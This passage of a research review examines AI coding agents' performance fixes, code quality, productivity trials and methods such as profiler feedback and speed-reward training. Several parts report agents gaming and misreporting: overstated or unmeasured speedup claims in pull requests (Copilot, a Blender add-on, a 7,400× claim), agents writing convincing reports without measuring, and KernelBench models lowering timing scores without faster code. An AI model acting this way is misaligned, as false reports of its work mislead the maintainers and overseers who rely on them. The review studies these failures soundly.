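Progress on this benchmark has been much slower than on SWE-bench Verified. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the Verified score rose from 82.6% to 96.2%, while the strict score fell from 14.8% to 14.3%. Part of the reason may be that Orlanski and colleagues wrote the problems themselves, so agents cannot have memorised the solutions until they appear online. It probably also matters that the two benchmarks demand different amounts of work.

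Orlanski and colleagues also measured whether the code became harder to maintain. One of their measures, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. They calculate the complexity of a function as

complexity = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

and count a function as very complex if it has more than ten such paths. Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, and four functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a complexity of 16 × 10 = 160, and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each. Erosion is 160 / 240, or 0.67. It rises when an agent keeps adding special cases to one big function instead of writing separate ones.

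Their other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Between the first and last checkpoints, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Depending on the model, 32% to 51% of the lines counted as verbose. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the figure for GPT-6 Astra at its extra-high setting is 16%, so the problem seems smaller in at least one newer model.

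The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects and had twice the erosion. The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Orlanski and colleagues based their list of wasteful patterns partly on code that agents had written and did not look as hard for wasteful habits typical of people.

The core features worked at 65% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 36% at the end. Poor early design may explain some of this drop, but later requests may also be harder in themselves. Researchers could separate these effects by giving agents the same final request with either their own code or a well-designed human version to build on.

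## AI-written code observed in real projects

In a real project, unlike in a benchmark, the agent or the person running it often chooses the problem. A maintainer then decides whether to accept the change, usually without an expert patch or hidden tests to check it against. Field studies can therefore show what agents work on, what evidence they offer for their changes, and how people respond. Their main weakness is selection bias, because researchers see only the work that somebody chose to publish, mostly in public projects.

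### How 1,262 performance fixes fared

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied performance fixes that agents had proposed to public projects. They started from AIDev, a dataset that includes 71,677 pull requests by six agents in projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). A text filter picked out 7,660 that seemed to describe a performance fix, and language models narrowed these down to 1,613. The researchers then read all 1,613 and kept 1,262, from 582 projects. Most of the rest added a feature or reorganised code and merely mentioned speed. The text filter probably missed about a tenth of the real fixes.

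The data end in October 2025, when 157 of the fixes were still open. Of the other 1,105, 625 (57%) had been merged. The data don't cover the agents of 2026.

| Agent | Closed fixes | Merged | Account that opens the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 408 | 73% | The user's |
| Claude Code | 51 | 73% | The user's |
| Jules | 15 | 73% | A bot's |
| Copilot | 397 | 50% | A bot's |
| Cursor | 89 | 42% | The user's |
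| Devin | 145 | 30% | A bot's |

These rates are a poor guide to which agent writes the best code, because people who run Codex, Cursor or Claude Code in their own projects can often merge the results themselves. For Codex, the person who ran the agent made 81% of the merges. Across the three agents, users merged their own agent's fixes 306 times. They made 209 of those merges within an hour, and 97% of these quick merges have no written comment from anyone.

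The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying sound, missed a bug in a 19-line Codex fix and merged it four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to store the frequencies in a recording so that zooming would not recalculate them. The new code checks for stored frequencies but never stores them for decoded audio, so the program still recalculates them every time.

Rejections took a median of about 24 hours, compared with 1.2 hours for merges. In 61% of rejections nobody gave a reason, and in only 3% did reviewers ask for a measurement. In one of these cases, Copilot had stored some frequently used values in a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim. When a reviewer asked how much time this would save, Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The pull request closed four hours after it opened.

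Some rejected fixes were reasonable in general but ignored how the project worked. In GitButler, a tool for managing code changes, each branch on the screen looked up the user's name and email separately. Copilot wrote a new service to store them for 30 seconds. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project's query system already had a cache. In another project, Copilot delayed loading some large libraries until the program received its first INIT command, which cut the reported loading time from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer answered that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still have to load them.

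### Why merging follows a project's history with the agent

A fix was more likely to end in a merge if the project had already merged other work by the same agent.

| Agent's earlier pull requests in the project | Fixes merged |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Some, but none merged | 31% |
| 1 to 4 merged | 51% |
| 5 to 19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

Projects that had merged a larger share of their earlier agent pull requests, of any kind, also merged more of the performance fixes. Those that had merged at most 40% of the earlier requests merged 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% merged 84%. When Qi and colleagues held the agent, the size of the change and other features constant, each ten-point rise in a project's earlier merge rate multiplied the odds of a merge by 1.3. A fix with a 50% chance of being merged would have about a 57% chance in a project whose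 rate was ten points higher.

Part of the explanation is who decides what to merge. Someone who runs Codex in their own project and merges nearly everything it writes will have a long record of merges and will probably merge the next fix too, while some other projects accept almost nothing from bot accounts. But agents may also write better code for some projects, such as those with clear instructions or simple designs, which would give maintainers good reason to keep accepting it. We can't tell from the merge records whether maintainers accept the code out of habit or because it has earned their trust.

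A case from crewAI, a toolkit for building agents, suggests that the author's identity can affect whether a change is accepted, even when the code is the same. The AI agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that put duplicate results into a prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days without activity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved it seven minutes later, and the developer merged it 14 minutes after opening it.

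Qi and colleagues also compared all agent and human pull requests from the first half of 2025 in five projects, including crewAI. Almost all the agent pull requests came from Devin. Maintainers and authors merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the humans'. Among pull requests approved by someone other than the author, the rates were 95% for agents and 96% for humans. Most of the gap came from people who merged their own work without approval, which a bot usually cannot do. People other than the author merged 39% of all the ag agents' pull requests and 35% of all the humans'.

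The content of a fix made little difference to whether it was merged. Merged and rejected fixes addressed similar causes of slowness, and fixes with a test were merged no more often than fixes without one. However, deletions made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes (0.26) than in rejected ones (0.15). For example, a Codex fix to the .NET library Proto.Actor replaced many separate random-number generators with a shared one. It added 32 lines and deleted 30, a share of 0.48, and its user merged it within eight minutes. A Codex fix to an online shop added 48 lines of caching code and deleted 9, a share of 0.16, and the owner closed it after four days. Maintainers may prefer fixes that replace code to fixes that add code they will have to maintain, but nobody has tested whether the same optimisation would be merged more often in a shorter form.

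### Did the rejected fixes work?

To find out whether the claimed speedups were real, Qi and colleagues drew 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. Seven could not run in the test setup. For each of the other 23, a Claude Opus agent ran the same workload three times on the old code and three times on the new. A claim passed if the fix delivered at least half of the promised improvement:

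measured speedup − 1 ≥ ½ × (claimed speedup − 1)

A fix with a claimed speedup of 3× therefore had to reach 2×. Six of the 23 fixes passed. Another four were faster than the old code but did not reach the required speedup. The other 13 showed no improvement: six were slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one did not contain the change it described.

One fix to the build tool Rsbuild changed the code that removes nested duplicates from a list of file paths. The new code was described as 2× to 7× faster, but it was slower at every list size tested, and with 1,000 paths it took two and a half times as long as the old code. A cache for an add-on to the 3D program Blender made one benchmark 57 times slower. The pull request had reported a gain, but its before and after profiles came from the same version of the code.

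Other rejected fixes worked well. Memory allocations in sift, a filtering library, fell from 218 to 27 per operation, and a chart component redrew 37 times less often. However, some faster fixes produced incorrect output. A fix to browser-use, which lets agents operate web pages, was 1.19 times as fast but found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a test page.

The agent had to invent the workload for 16 of the 23 fixes. An invented workload may miss the situation in which a fix helps, so some of the failed claims could be true on the authors' own data. This explanation is less plausible for a slowdown at every tested size or a missing change.

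### Did the merged fixes work?

For merged fixes, the researchers used a stricter procedure. They took 30 that had changed a test and ran the old and new code 12 times each on three sizes of input. A fix met the delivery criterion if, on the largest input, it was at least 5% faster by a statistically reliable margin and reached any speedup claimed in its description.

Eighteen of the 30 met the criterion. Three were faster, but by less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or were slower. The result could depend heavily on the input. One fix to the Java library java-util replaced a search through every key in a table with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search. The new code was 9% slower with four keys, the size in the project's own test, but 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys.

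The researchers also generated tests for the changed lines and compared both versions' outputs. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the new code behaved differently in ways that the description did not mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was supposed to handle. The java-util search could miss a key that had a valid entry if the program had inserted its keys in descending order. In a library that checks users' permissions, the faster code could refuse an action that the user's parent role allowed.

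Tests in the pull requests rarely revealed such problems or even checked speed. Of the 28 fixes whose tests could run on the old code, 17 had tests that also passed on it, so those tests could not show whether the fix had done anything. One Copilot test in Rsbuild requires a function to finish in 100 milliseconds. The original code took only 0.041 milliseconds, so the test would fail only if the function became more than 2,000 times slower. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the agent patches that pass a benchmark's tests, but Qi and colleagues' re-runs show that people also merge patches that do not work as described.

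The true rate of that mistake is uncertain. If the samples were random, 18 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 75%, and 6 out of 23 with a rate of about 13% to 46%. Neither sample represents all fixes. The merged fixes had to be easy to build and run without a database, a network or a graphics processor, which favoured small changes whose gains can easily disappear in a larger program.

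60% of the merged fixes passed and only 26% of the rejected ones did, but this doesn't show that maintainers can recognise good fixes, because the two groups often faced different tests. All the rejected fixes in the sample had reported a measurement, and most had to reach a specific number they had claimed. Twenty of the 30 merged fixes claimed no number, so a reliable gain of 5% was enough. A fair comparison would put random samples of both groups through the same tests.

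### What agents and humans offer as evidence

*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' evidence with that of human programmers. The study used 1,130 performance pull requests by agents and 1,130 by people from the same set of projects, with equal numbers from each week between December 2024 and June 2026. Three language models classified the evidence in each pull request.

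| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Reported some validation | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Of those with validation: mainly a benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Of those with validation: mainly reasoning about the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Of those with validation: at least one performance figure | 50.9% | 52.4% |

"Validation" here includes even an argument that the new code must be faster because it does less work, whether or not anyone ran it. The researchers' software found no performance figure in about half of the pull requests with validation, both for those written by agents and for those written by people.

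The group's pilot study, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), had found a much wider gap, with validation in 45.7% of agents' pull requests and 63.6% of humans'. That comparison included only 77 human pull requests, which came from more popular projects than the agents' did. Agents have also since come to use benchmarks more often. Benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of agents' validated pull requests in spring 2025 and 60.1% a year later, while the share for humans rose from 49.4% to 58.7%.

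Some reported benchmarks may not be real. The pilot study mentions an agent that claimed a 7,400× speedup without including any benchmark code. Peng and colleagues did not run any of the programs, and they note that agents may have learned to write convincing reports without getting better at measuring. Qi and colleagues' failed re-runs make this a serious possibility, although most of the shift towards benchmarks came after the fixes they re-ran.

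Agents and humans both tended to leave out the drawbacks of their changes. For example, a cache saves time by using more memory, but of 96 pull requests that reported saving time through caching or buffering, only 17 also reported that memory use had gone up. The share was almost the same for both groups.

Some of the human authors may have had help from AI. The researchers removed pull requests with visible signs of it, but code pasted in from a model leaves none. One researcher also checked a sample by hand and found that about a sixth of the pull requests their software had labelled as performance work were about something else.

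### METR's trial with experienced developers

Merge records cannot show how a project would have gone without AI, so researchers need an experiment to find out. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), published by METR in July 2025, reports a randomised trial of sixteen developers working on codebases they knew well. On average, the developers had five years' experience on their project, and the codebases had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly of two hours or less, and estimated how long each would take. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

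Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

Participants often blamed the AI's lack of information about their project. One compared it to a new contributor and said that it "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another explained that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which the model had no information about. Developers keep much of this information in their heads, so a model cannot get it from the code. A third participant lost time finding and removing changes that the AI had made in unrelated places.

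The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew how to do. On unfamiliar tasks, the AI could help even a project's own experts, and it told one developer about a test function in the codebase that he hadn't known existed. These comments came from interviews and notes, and the researchers sometimes asked leading questions, so the comments are weaker evidence than the measured times.

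The study also covered only certain kinds of work. One participant, writing on domenic.me, says he used it to get through a backlog of bug reports, missing tests and feature requests, which he divided into 19 small items. The result does not describe the tools of late 2026, and Becker and colleagues warn that it may not apply to new projects or to developers in an unfamiliar codebase.

METR (2026) tried to update the result with newer tools. Starting in August 2025, it ran a similar experiment with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

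METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed also held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. One developer said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

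The remaining data fit this explanation. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) calculates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

More recent estimates are much higher but come from weaker methods. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median self-reported speedup was 3×. The first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be, and METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of the value AI added to their work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated in July that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He started from the company's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that each line of new code was as good as a line of old code. Some of his colleagues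 disagree with the modelling.

### A database that read every row

Two programs from early 2026 show how agents can fail when they write a large system from scratch. A close reading of a whole program can reveal the cause of a failure, but two cases are not enough to estimate how often such failures happen, especially since people tend to write about the most striking ones.

The first is a version of the database SQLite that a language model rewrote in Rust. It compiled, passed its tests and could read and write SQLite's files. In March 2026, the KatanaQuant blog compared it with the original in *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code*. SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds to look up rows by primary key (the column that identifies each row) in a table of 100 rows. The rewrite took 1,815 milliseconds, about 20,000 times as long.

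SQLite stores a table's rows in a tree, sorted by an internal row number. To find a row by its number, SQLite starts at the top of the tree and follows one branch at each level, skipping most of the rows. If a table's id column is a whole-number primary key, SQLite uses id as the row number, so it can find id = 5 the same way.

The rewrite had such a tree too, but used it only if the query called the column by one of SQLite's three built-in names for the row number. In simplified form:

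```python
# The rewrite
if column in ("rowid", "_rowid_", "oid"):
    search_tree(value)
else:
    scan_whole_table(value)

# What SQLite does
if column in ("rowid", "_rowid_", "oid") or is_integer_primary_key(column):
    search_tree(value)
else:
    scan_whole_table(value)
```

A search for id = 5 therefore read the whole table, though it still gave the right answer. The missing condition was a small link between two parts of the program. One part recorded that id was the primary key, but the part that planned the search did not use that information.

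The scan does not explain the whole slowdown. In a table of 100 rows, a scan needs 100 comparisons, only about 14 times as many as the 7 or so needed by a tree search, which halves the possibilities at each step. The scan would matter far more with a million rows, where it would need a million comparisons and the tree search about 20. The post also lists work that the rewrite repeated unnecessarily, such as copying each page of data into new memory and re-reading the table definitions between statements. Each of these steps would add little to a slow query, but they take very long compared with a lookup that SQLite finishes in about a microsecond.

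### A C compiler written by 16 agents

The second program is a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, Carlini of Anthropic describes how he set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write one for C. The agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, at a cost of almost $20,000. Their compiler could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

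The programs it compiled were slow. Carlini reports that even with all its optimisations switched on, its output was less efficient than that of GCC, a standard compiler, with all optimisations switched off. He gives no running times, but GCC without optimisation is a low bar. Consider a loop that adds up a list of numbers:

```c
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    total = total + a[i];
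```

Without optimisation, GCC normally produces instructions that fetch the total from memory, add one number and write the total back on every pass through the loop. When optimising, it keeps the total in a register, a small, very fast store inside the processor, until the loop ends. Carlini had asked for an optimising compiler and had assigned one agent to make the compiler's output efficient, so the agents had not simply overlooked speed.

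Towards the end, the agents also frequently broke working code when they added features or fixed bugs. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but he still could not remove several of the compiler's limitations. For example, one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs requires code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that part.

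Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, was nevertheless impressed by the design. In a review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, he likens it to a "competent textbook implementation".

Carlini chose the project to find the limits of what the model could do. The task suited agents because C compilers have large test suites and GCC could serve as a reference. When the agents got stuck compiling Linux, he had GCC compile most of the files and the agents' compiler the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files their compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down by moving more files to GCC. Few projects have a finished program that can be used to check a new one piece by piece, so agents may find it harder to get other systems of this size working.

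## Experiments with profilers, plans, repeated attempts and training

A coding agent that speeds up a program less than an expert does may have missed the bottleneck, stopped too soon, or been unable to write the faster code. Researchers often can't tell which from the agent's log, because an agent that never found the bottleneck never tried to fix it. Several research groups have therefore given agents something they lacked, such as a profile or the expert's plan, and measured how much the agents' scores rose.

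### Profiler feedback

In *PerfAgent*'s workflow, the harness does the profiling. Before the agent starts, the harness runs the workload for ten seconds and records 100 times a second which function is running, in compiled C code as well as in Python. A language model then briefly summarizes where the program is slowest, based on these records. When the agent submits a patch, the harness rebuilds the project, runs the existing tests that the changes could affect, and times and profiles the new version. It then returns the results and prompts the agent to improve the code further. The agent has up to five submissions, and the fastest correct one counts.

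In the GSO task on replacing text in NumPy arrays, GPT-5.1's first two submissions added shortcuts around the old code, for speedups of 1.40× and 2.36×. The profile showed that the code still spent a lot of time creating a separate object for every element, so the agent wrote a new C function that avoids this and reached 5.56×. Its fourth version removed a repeated calculation of text lengths and reached 5.87×. The fifth was slightly slower, so the harness kept the fourth.

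The researchers also tested versions of the workflow that left out some of the feedback. The table gives the share of tasks on which GPT-5.1 matched the expert, after correction for benchmark gaming.

| Feedback after each submission | GSO | SWE-fficiency (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None (OpenHands, one submission) | 19.6% | 26% |
| Timing | 29.4% | 46% |
| Timing and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Timing and profiler | 34.4% | 57% |
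| Timing, profiler and tests | 39.2% | 74% |

The first row is an imperfect baseline because the other versions run in a different harness, mini-SWE-agent. The clearest comparison is between the third and last rows, which differ only in the profiler. Adding the profiler nearly doubled the score on GSO and raised it by 28 points on SWE-fficiency. The researchers ran each version once, so the five-point gain on GSO from adding the profiler without tests could be chance. The drop from 29.4% to 20.6% when they added tests alone could also be chance.

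GPT-5.1 evidently had much of the skill it needed but not enough information about where the programs spent their time. Its score rose from 31.0% to 50.0% on the Python tasks in GSO, and from 11.7% to 31.7% even on the tasks where the expert had edited low-level code. Kimi K2, a weaker model, gained less, rising from 22% to 32% on SWE-fficiency and from 3.9% to 5.9%, or two tasks, on GSO. It often failed to find the relevant part of the profile or to carry out the optimisation that the profile pointed to.

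Giving an agent instructions for profiling is less effective than profiling the code for it. GPT-5.1 matched the expert on 16.7% of GSO tasks and 44% of the SWE-fficiency sample when it had only instructions for the profiler and could choose when to use it.

The full workflow cost an average of $2.88 per task on GSO and $4.25 on SWE-fficiency, compared with about $2 for one ordinary attempt in OpenHands. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $10 per task increased the SWE-fficiency score only from 74% to 77%. The workflow also depends on the project having good tests. The tool that selects tests tracks only Python code, so an agent can break a C function without the error being detected before the final grading.

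### Agents that benchmark their own fixes

*PerfBench* (Garg, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sundaresan, 2025) tested a simpler change on 81 performance bugs from projects that use .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. In one bug, a QR code library ran out of memory and crashed. The ordinary OpenHands prompt had instructions to reproduce the error, fix it and check that it was gone. With the new prompt, the agent was told to write a benchmark and run it before and after the fix. The researchers also shortened the benchmark's output, which can exceed 10,000 tokens, to its summary table.

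With these changes, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 3 successes to 16, or from about 4% to 20%, and GPT-4.1 went from 1 to 12. The average cost per task fell from $7.92 to $5.03 for Sonnet 4 but rose from $15.42 to $23.08 for GPT-4.1.

Some of the rise may come from the scoring. PerfBench passes a fix only if at least one of the agent's own benchmarks improves, none gets worse, and the project's unit tests pass. The ordinary prompt did not ask for a benchmark, so an agent could fix the bug and still fail because it had not supplied one. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a poor benchmark can hide a correct fix. An agent can also pass by speeding up something other than the reported problem, and it does not have to match the developer's speedup. This makes the result weaker evidence for the value of measurement than the profiler trials, which used independent timings.

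### Giving the agent the expert's plan

Agents seem to struggle with more than finding the right optimisation, because they still fail most tasks in one attempt when it is described to them. Shetty and colleagues tested this on GSO in 2025. They showed o4-mini each expert patch and had it write five plans that described the strategy and the changes to make in particular files. They gave these plans to o4-mini agents that had not seen the patch. The agents matched the expert on only 5.7% of tasks in one attempt, and five attempts with plans did just 9 points better than five without.

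Carrying out the optimisation was therefore a serious obstacle in itself for o4-mini. Because a model wrote the plans, they may have left out an important detail, and a patch with the right strategy still failed if it reached less than 95% of the expert's speed. These problems could explain some failures but probably not more than 90% of them. In the Java study by Yi and colleagues, a description of the problem helped the same model more, but success there was judged against a speedup of 1.5× rather than the expert's result.

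The profiler trials suggest that implementation was less of an obstacle for GPT-5.1 than for o4-mini, which was released half a year earlier. GPT-5.1 received only measurements, not a description of a solution, and still wrote many successful low-level patches. Repeating the plan experiment with a current model would show how much of the remaining gap is due to diagnosis. Giving a model a plan is of little practical use, because somebody has to solve the task before they can write the plan.

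### Planning and revising short programs

On short programs, a model can make its own plan. In *LLM4EFFI*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models propose five algorithms for each problem and estimate how each algorithm's running time would grow with the input. The models then wrote code and checked it against 20 tests they had written themselves. The table compares this method with two that revise a finished program, all using DeepSeek-V3 on ENAMEL.

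| Method | eff@1 | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for correct and efficient code | 0.511 | 86.6% |
| Revise using the model's own suggestions | 0.458 | 75.4% |
| Revise using a profile | 0.522 | 83.8% |
| Plan the algorithm first | 0.604 | 89.4% |

Wrong programs score zero on eff@1, so part of the gain comes from correctness. Dividing each score by the share of correct programs leaves an increase from about 0.59 to 0.68. Ye and colleagues argue that revision achieves little because it usually keeps the first program's algorithm. Planning does not always help much, though, as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gained less than 0.01 from it.

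Revision can also break working code. *Do LLMs Dream of Energy-Efficient Code?* (Di Bernardo, Capozzi and colleagues, 2026) measured the electricity that programs used on 812 EffiBench problems. GPT-4o's correct programs used 1.68 times as much energy as the human solutions on average. After GPT-4o revised its programs with a profile, this ratio fell to 1.32, but the share of correct programs also fell, from 78.5% to 71.9%. The averages cover only correct programs, so some of the apparent saving may come from inefficient programs that broke and were no longer counted.

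Just asking GPT-4o for energy-efficient code increased its programs' energy use by 17% on average, compared with its ordinary solutions to the same problems. Energy use fell by at least 10% on 167 problems and rose by at least 10% on 202, so the request mostly added variation. All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier.

### Repeated attempts

Shetty and colleagues gave agents a budget of 400 steps per task on GSO and compared one long attempt with eight attempts of 50 steps each.

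| | One attempt of up to 400 steps | Best of eight attempts of up to 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0% | 11.8% |

One reason is that the agent stops early, leaving many of a long run's steps unused. A new attempt also gives the agent another chance to start in the right place. Attempts after the eighth added little.

The researchers used the hidden tests to pick the best patch, as in GPT-5.1's best-of-five results described earlier. Those five OpenHands attempts cost $11.01 per task on GSO and $9.91 on SWE-fficiency. The full workflow in *PerfAgent* cost less than half as much. After correction for gaming, it scored 6 points higher than the best of five on SWE-fficiency, a difference that could be chance, and 13 points higher on GSO, where better information helped more than repeated attempts.

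### Search systems and AlgoTune

Evolutionary search extends repeated attempts to a hundred rounds or more. A model writes a program, and software tests and times it. The software stores the best versions and shows some of them to the model with their scores, and the model writes new variants. At the end, the search returns the fastest program that passed the tests. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made this method widely known in 2025, and OpenEvolve is a similar open-source system.

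Epoch AI describes AlgoTune as 154 tasks, such as compressing or encrypting data, in which a model has to write code that runs faster than an implementation from a popular library. The benchmark's own harness lets the model edit, run, profile and check its code until a fixed budget runs out. The model's score is the harmonic mean of its speedups across the tasks.

Scores are still modest. According to *SEDIMA* (October 2026), GPT-5.4 reached a best average of 1.48× in 100 rounds of OpenEvolve. With SEDIMA, which stores lessons from earlier runs and retrieves them in later ones, the model reached that level after 55 rounds instead of 78. The saving in computation may be smaller, since the comparison counts rounds and not the model's total work.

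A model can score low despite very large gains on some tasks, because the harmonic mean gives those gains little weight. In Dria's *Towards Open Evolutionary Agents*, a company report on 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04× on 30 AlgoTune tasks even though it made one program almost 96 times as fast. Doubling the search from 100 to 200 rounds had raised its score from 1.64× to 2.04×.

Other recent systems try to use fewer or better-chosen attempts. On a route-planning problem, *AlgoEvo* (2026) needed 39 evaluations to beat a rival that used 500, but the saving in tokens was smaller, with 2.9 million used against the rival's 4.1 million. It searches for shorter routes, not faster programs, so the result may not carry over to program speed. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) reports that, on mathematical problems, OpenEvolve-style search did not consistently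 beat simpler ways of dividing up the attempts, and that the choice of model made a large difference.

Constantly timing the code does not guarantee new ideas either. *RL4RLA* (2026) applied AlgoTune's harness to matrix problems where some known fast methods use random sampling. GPT-4o found no random-sampling method in 20 rounds per task, though a current model with a larger budget might.

Search makes weak tests more dangerous, because it tries many programs and keeps the fastest that passes. If each candidate has a 1% chance of skipping necessary work in a way that the tests miss, a search through 100 candidates has a 63% chance of producing at least one such program, and the search is likely to keep it because it is fast. A program can also be correct but tuned too closely to the inputs used in the search. *EPOCH* (2026), a search system unrelated to Epoch AI, beat four rivals by 23%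 to 31% on average during development on 12 AlgoTune tasks. On separate test inputs, it kept clear leads on two tasks but fell behind on a third, which involves splitting a matrix into two smaller ones.

### KernelBench

KernelBench tests how well models write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on graphics processors. When it came out in 2025, *KernelBench* reported that the best models matched PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on fewer than 20% of tasks. Feedback from running and profiling the code improved the results. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the baseline on 77% of tasks, according to *Kernel Generation on KernelBench AVG Level-1 2 3*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand. It ran in a specialised harness called Kernel-Smith, which may account for some of the rise.

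*SOL-ExecBench* compares the speed of 235 kernels with the fastest the hardware allows, because beating PyTorch does not show how much faster a kernel could still get.

Timing scores for kernels are also easy to game. In *KernelBench v0.1*, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that models find ways to lower the measured time without making the calculation faster, and that they find new ways after each fix. The lab recommends that people inspect any kernel with a high score, but the benchmark results don't include this extra work. *ISO-Bench*, which has 54 tasks from software that runs language models, also uses a language model to assess each patch because timing scores can be gamed.

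### Training models to write faster code

All of these remedies add work every time someone uses the model. Training could instead teach a model to write faster code on its first attempt. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, software scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones. Developers already use this method to reward correct code, so an obvious next step is to reward shorter running times too.

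Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, found that rewarding faster code during training barely helps with ordinary tests. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on programming-contest problems and counted a program as a success if it was correct and among the fastest half of human solutions. Training for correctness alone gave a success rate of 18.0%. Adding a reward for shorter running times gave 18.0% or 18.9%, depending on the reward formula.

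The timing measurements were too noisy to learn from. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so small delays could decide which program looked faster. When the researchers re-ran unchanged programs on the training machines, a program's rank among the human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentage points.

Chambon and colleagues changed the setup by generating larger inputs, timing programs on separate machines, and scoring each program's speed by its rank among human solutions to the same problem, with no credit for wrong answers. They also adjusted the training procedure to cope with noisy scores. The table gives the share of programs that were both correct and among the fastest half.

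| Model | Trained for correctness | Trained for correctness and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.0% | 31.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.1% | 39.6% |
| CWM 32B | 30.7% | 50.4% |

The better tests alone raised the 7B model's score only to 20.6%, so most of its gain came from the speed reward and the steadier training. The share of correct programs did not fall. A correct human solution picked at random has, by definition, about a 50% chance of being in the fastest half. CWM, a model from Meta, also reached about 50%, even though its wrong answers count as failures.

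Training also improved the models' results over repeated attempts. With ten attempts per problem, the 7B model found at least one fast, correct program for 56.1% of problems, up from 41.1%. Huang and colleagues suspected that models write slow code partly because nothing in their training favoured fast code, and these results support that. But the best human programmers still improved on the usual growth rate of the running time, for example from O(n²) to O(n), more often than the trained model did, in 22% of cases compared with 13%.

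A poorly designed reward can make a model's programs worse. Some of the time limits that Chambon and colleagues tried cut the share of correct programs by 17% to 27%. They also cite Afterburner, a 2025 system that trains a model to revise programs using their running times. Its programs became faster on average, but the share slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%. *RLPF* (2026) points out that raw speedups are hard to compare between tasks, because a 2× gain may be trivial on one and impossible on another. A reward based only on speedup also gives no information about programs that crash.

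Training requires a lot of computation up front. Each run took 64 Nvidia H100 processors about a day for the 7B model and 256 of them a day and a half for the larger ones. Much of the time in such training goes to running the generated code to score it. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that this roughly doubled training time for two models, compared with simple checks of the text. Training also needs better tests than ordinary use does, because a model can learn to write faulty code that the tests miss. Chambon and colleagues started with 12,275 problems, added 430,215 correctness tests, and kept 1,302 problems whose tests and timings they trusted. New tests for a contest problem can be checked against hundreds of human solutions, but a function in a large codebase usually has only one.

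## Whether the limits are fundamental or temporary

Researchers explain the weaknesses of model-written code in different ways, and each explanation leads to a different forecast. If models write slow code because of how language models work, larger ones will still do it. If they do it because developers haven't trained them to write fast code or given them a profiler, the problem should shrink as developers do both.

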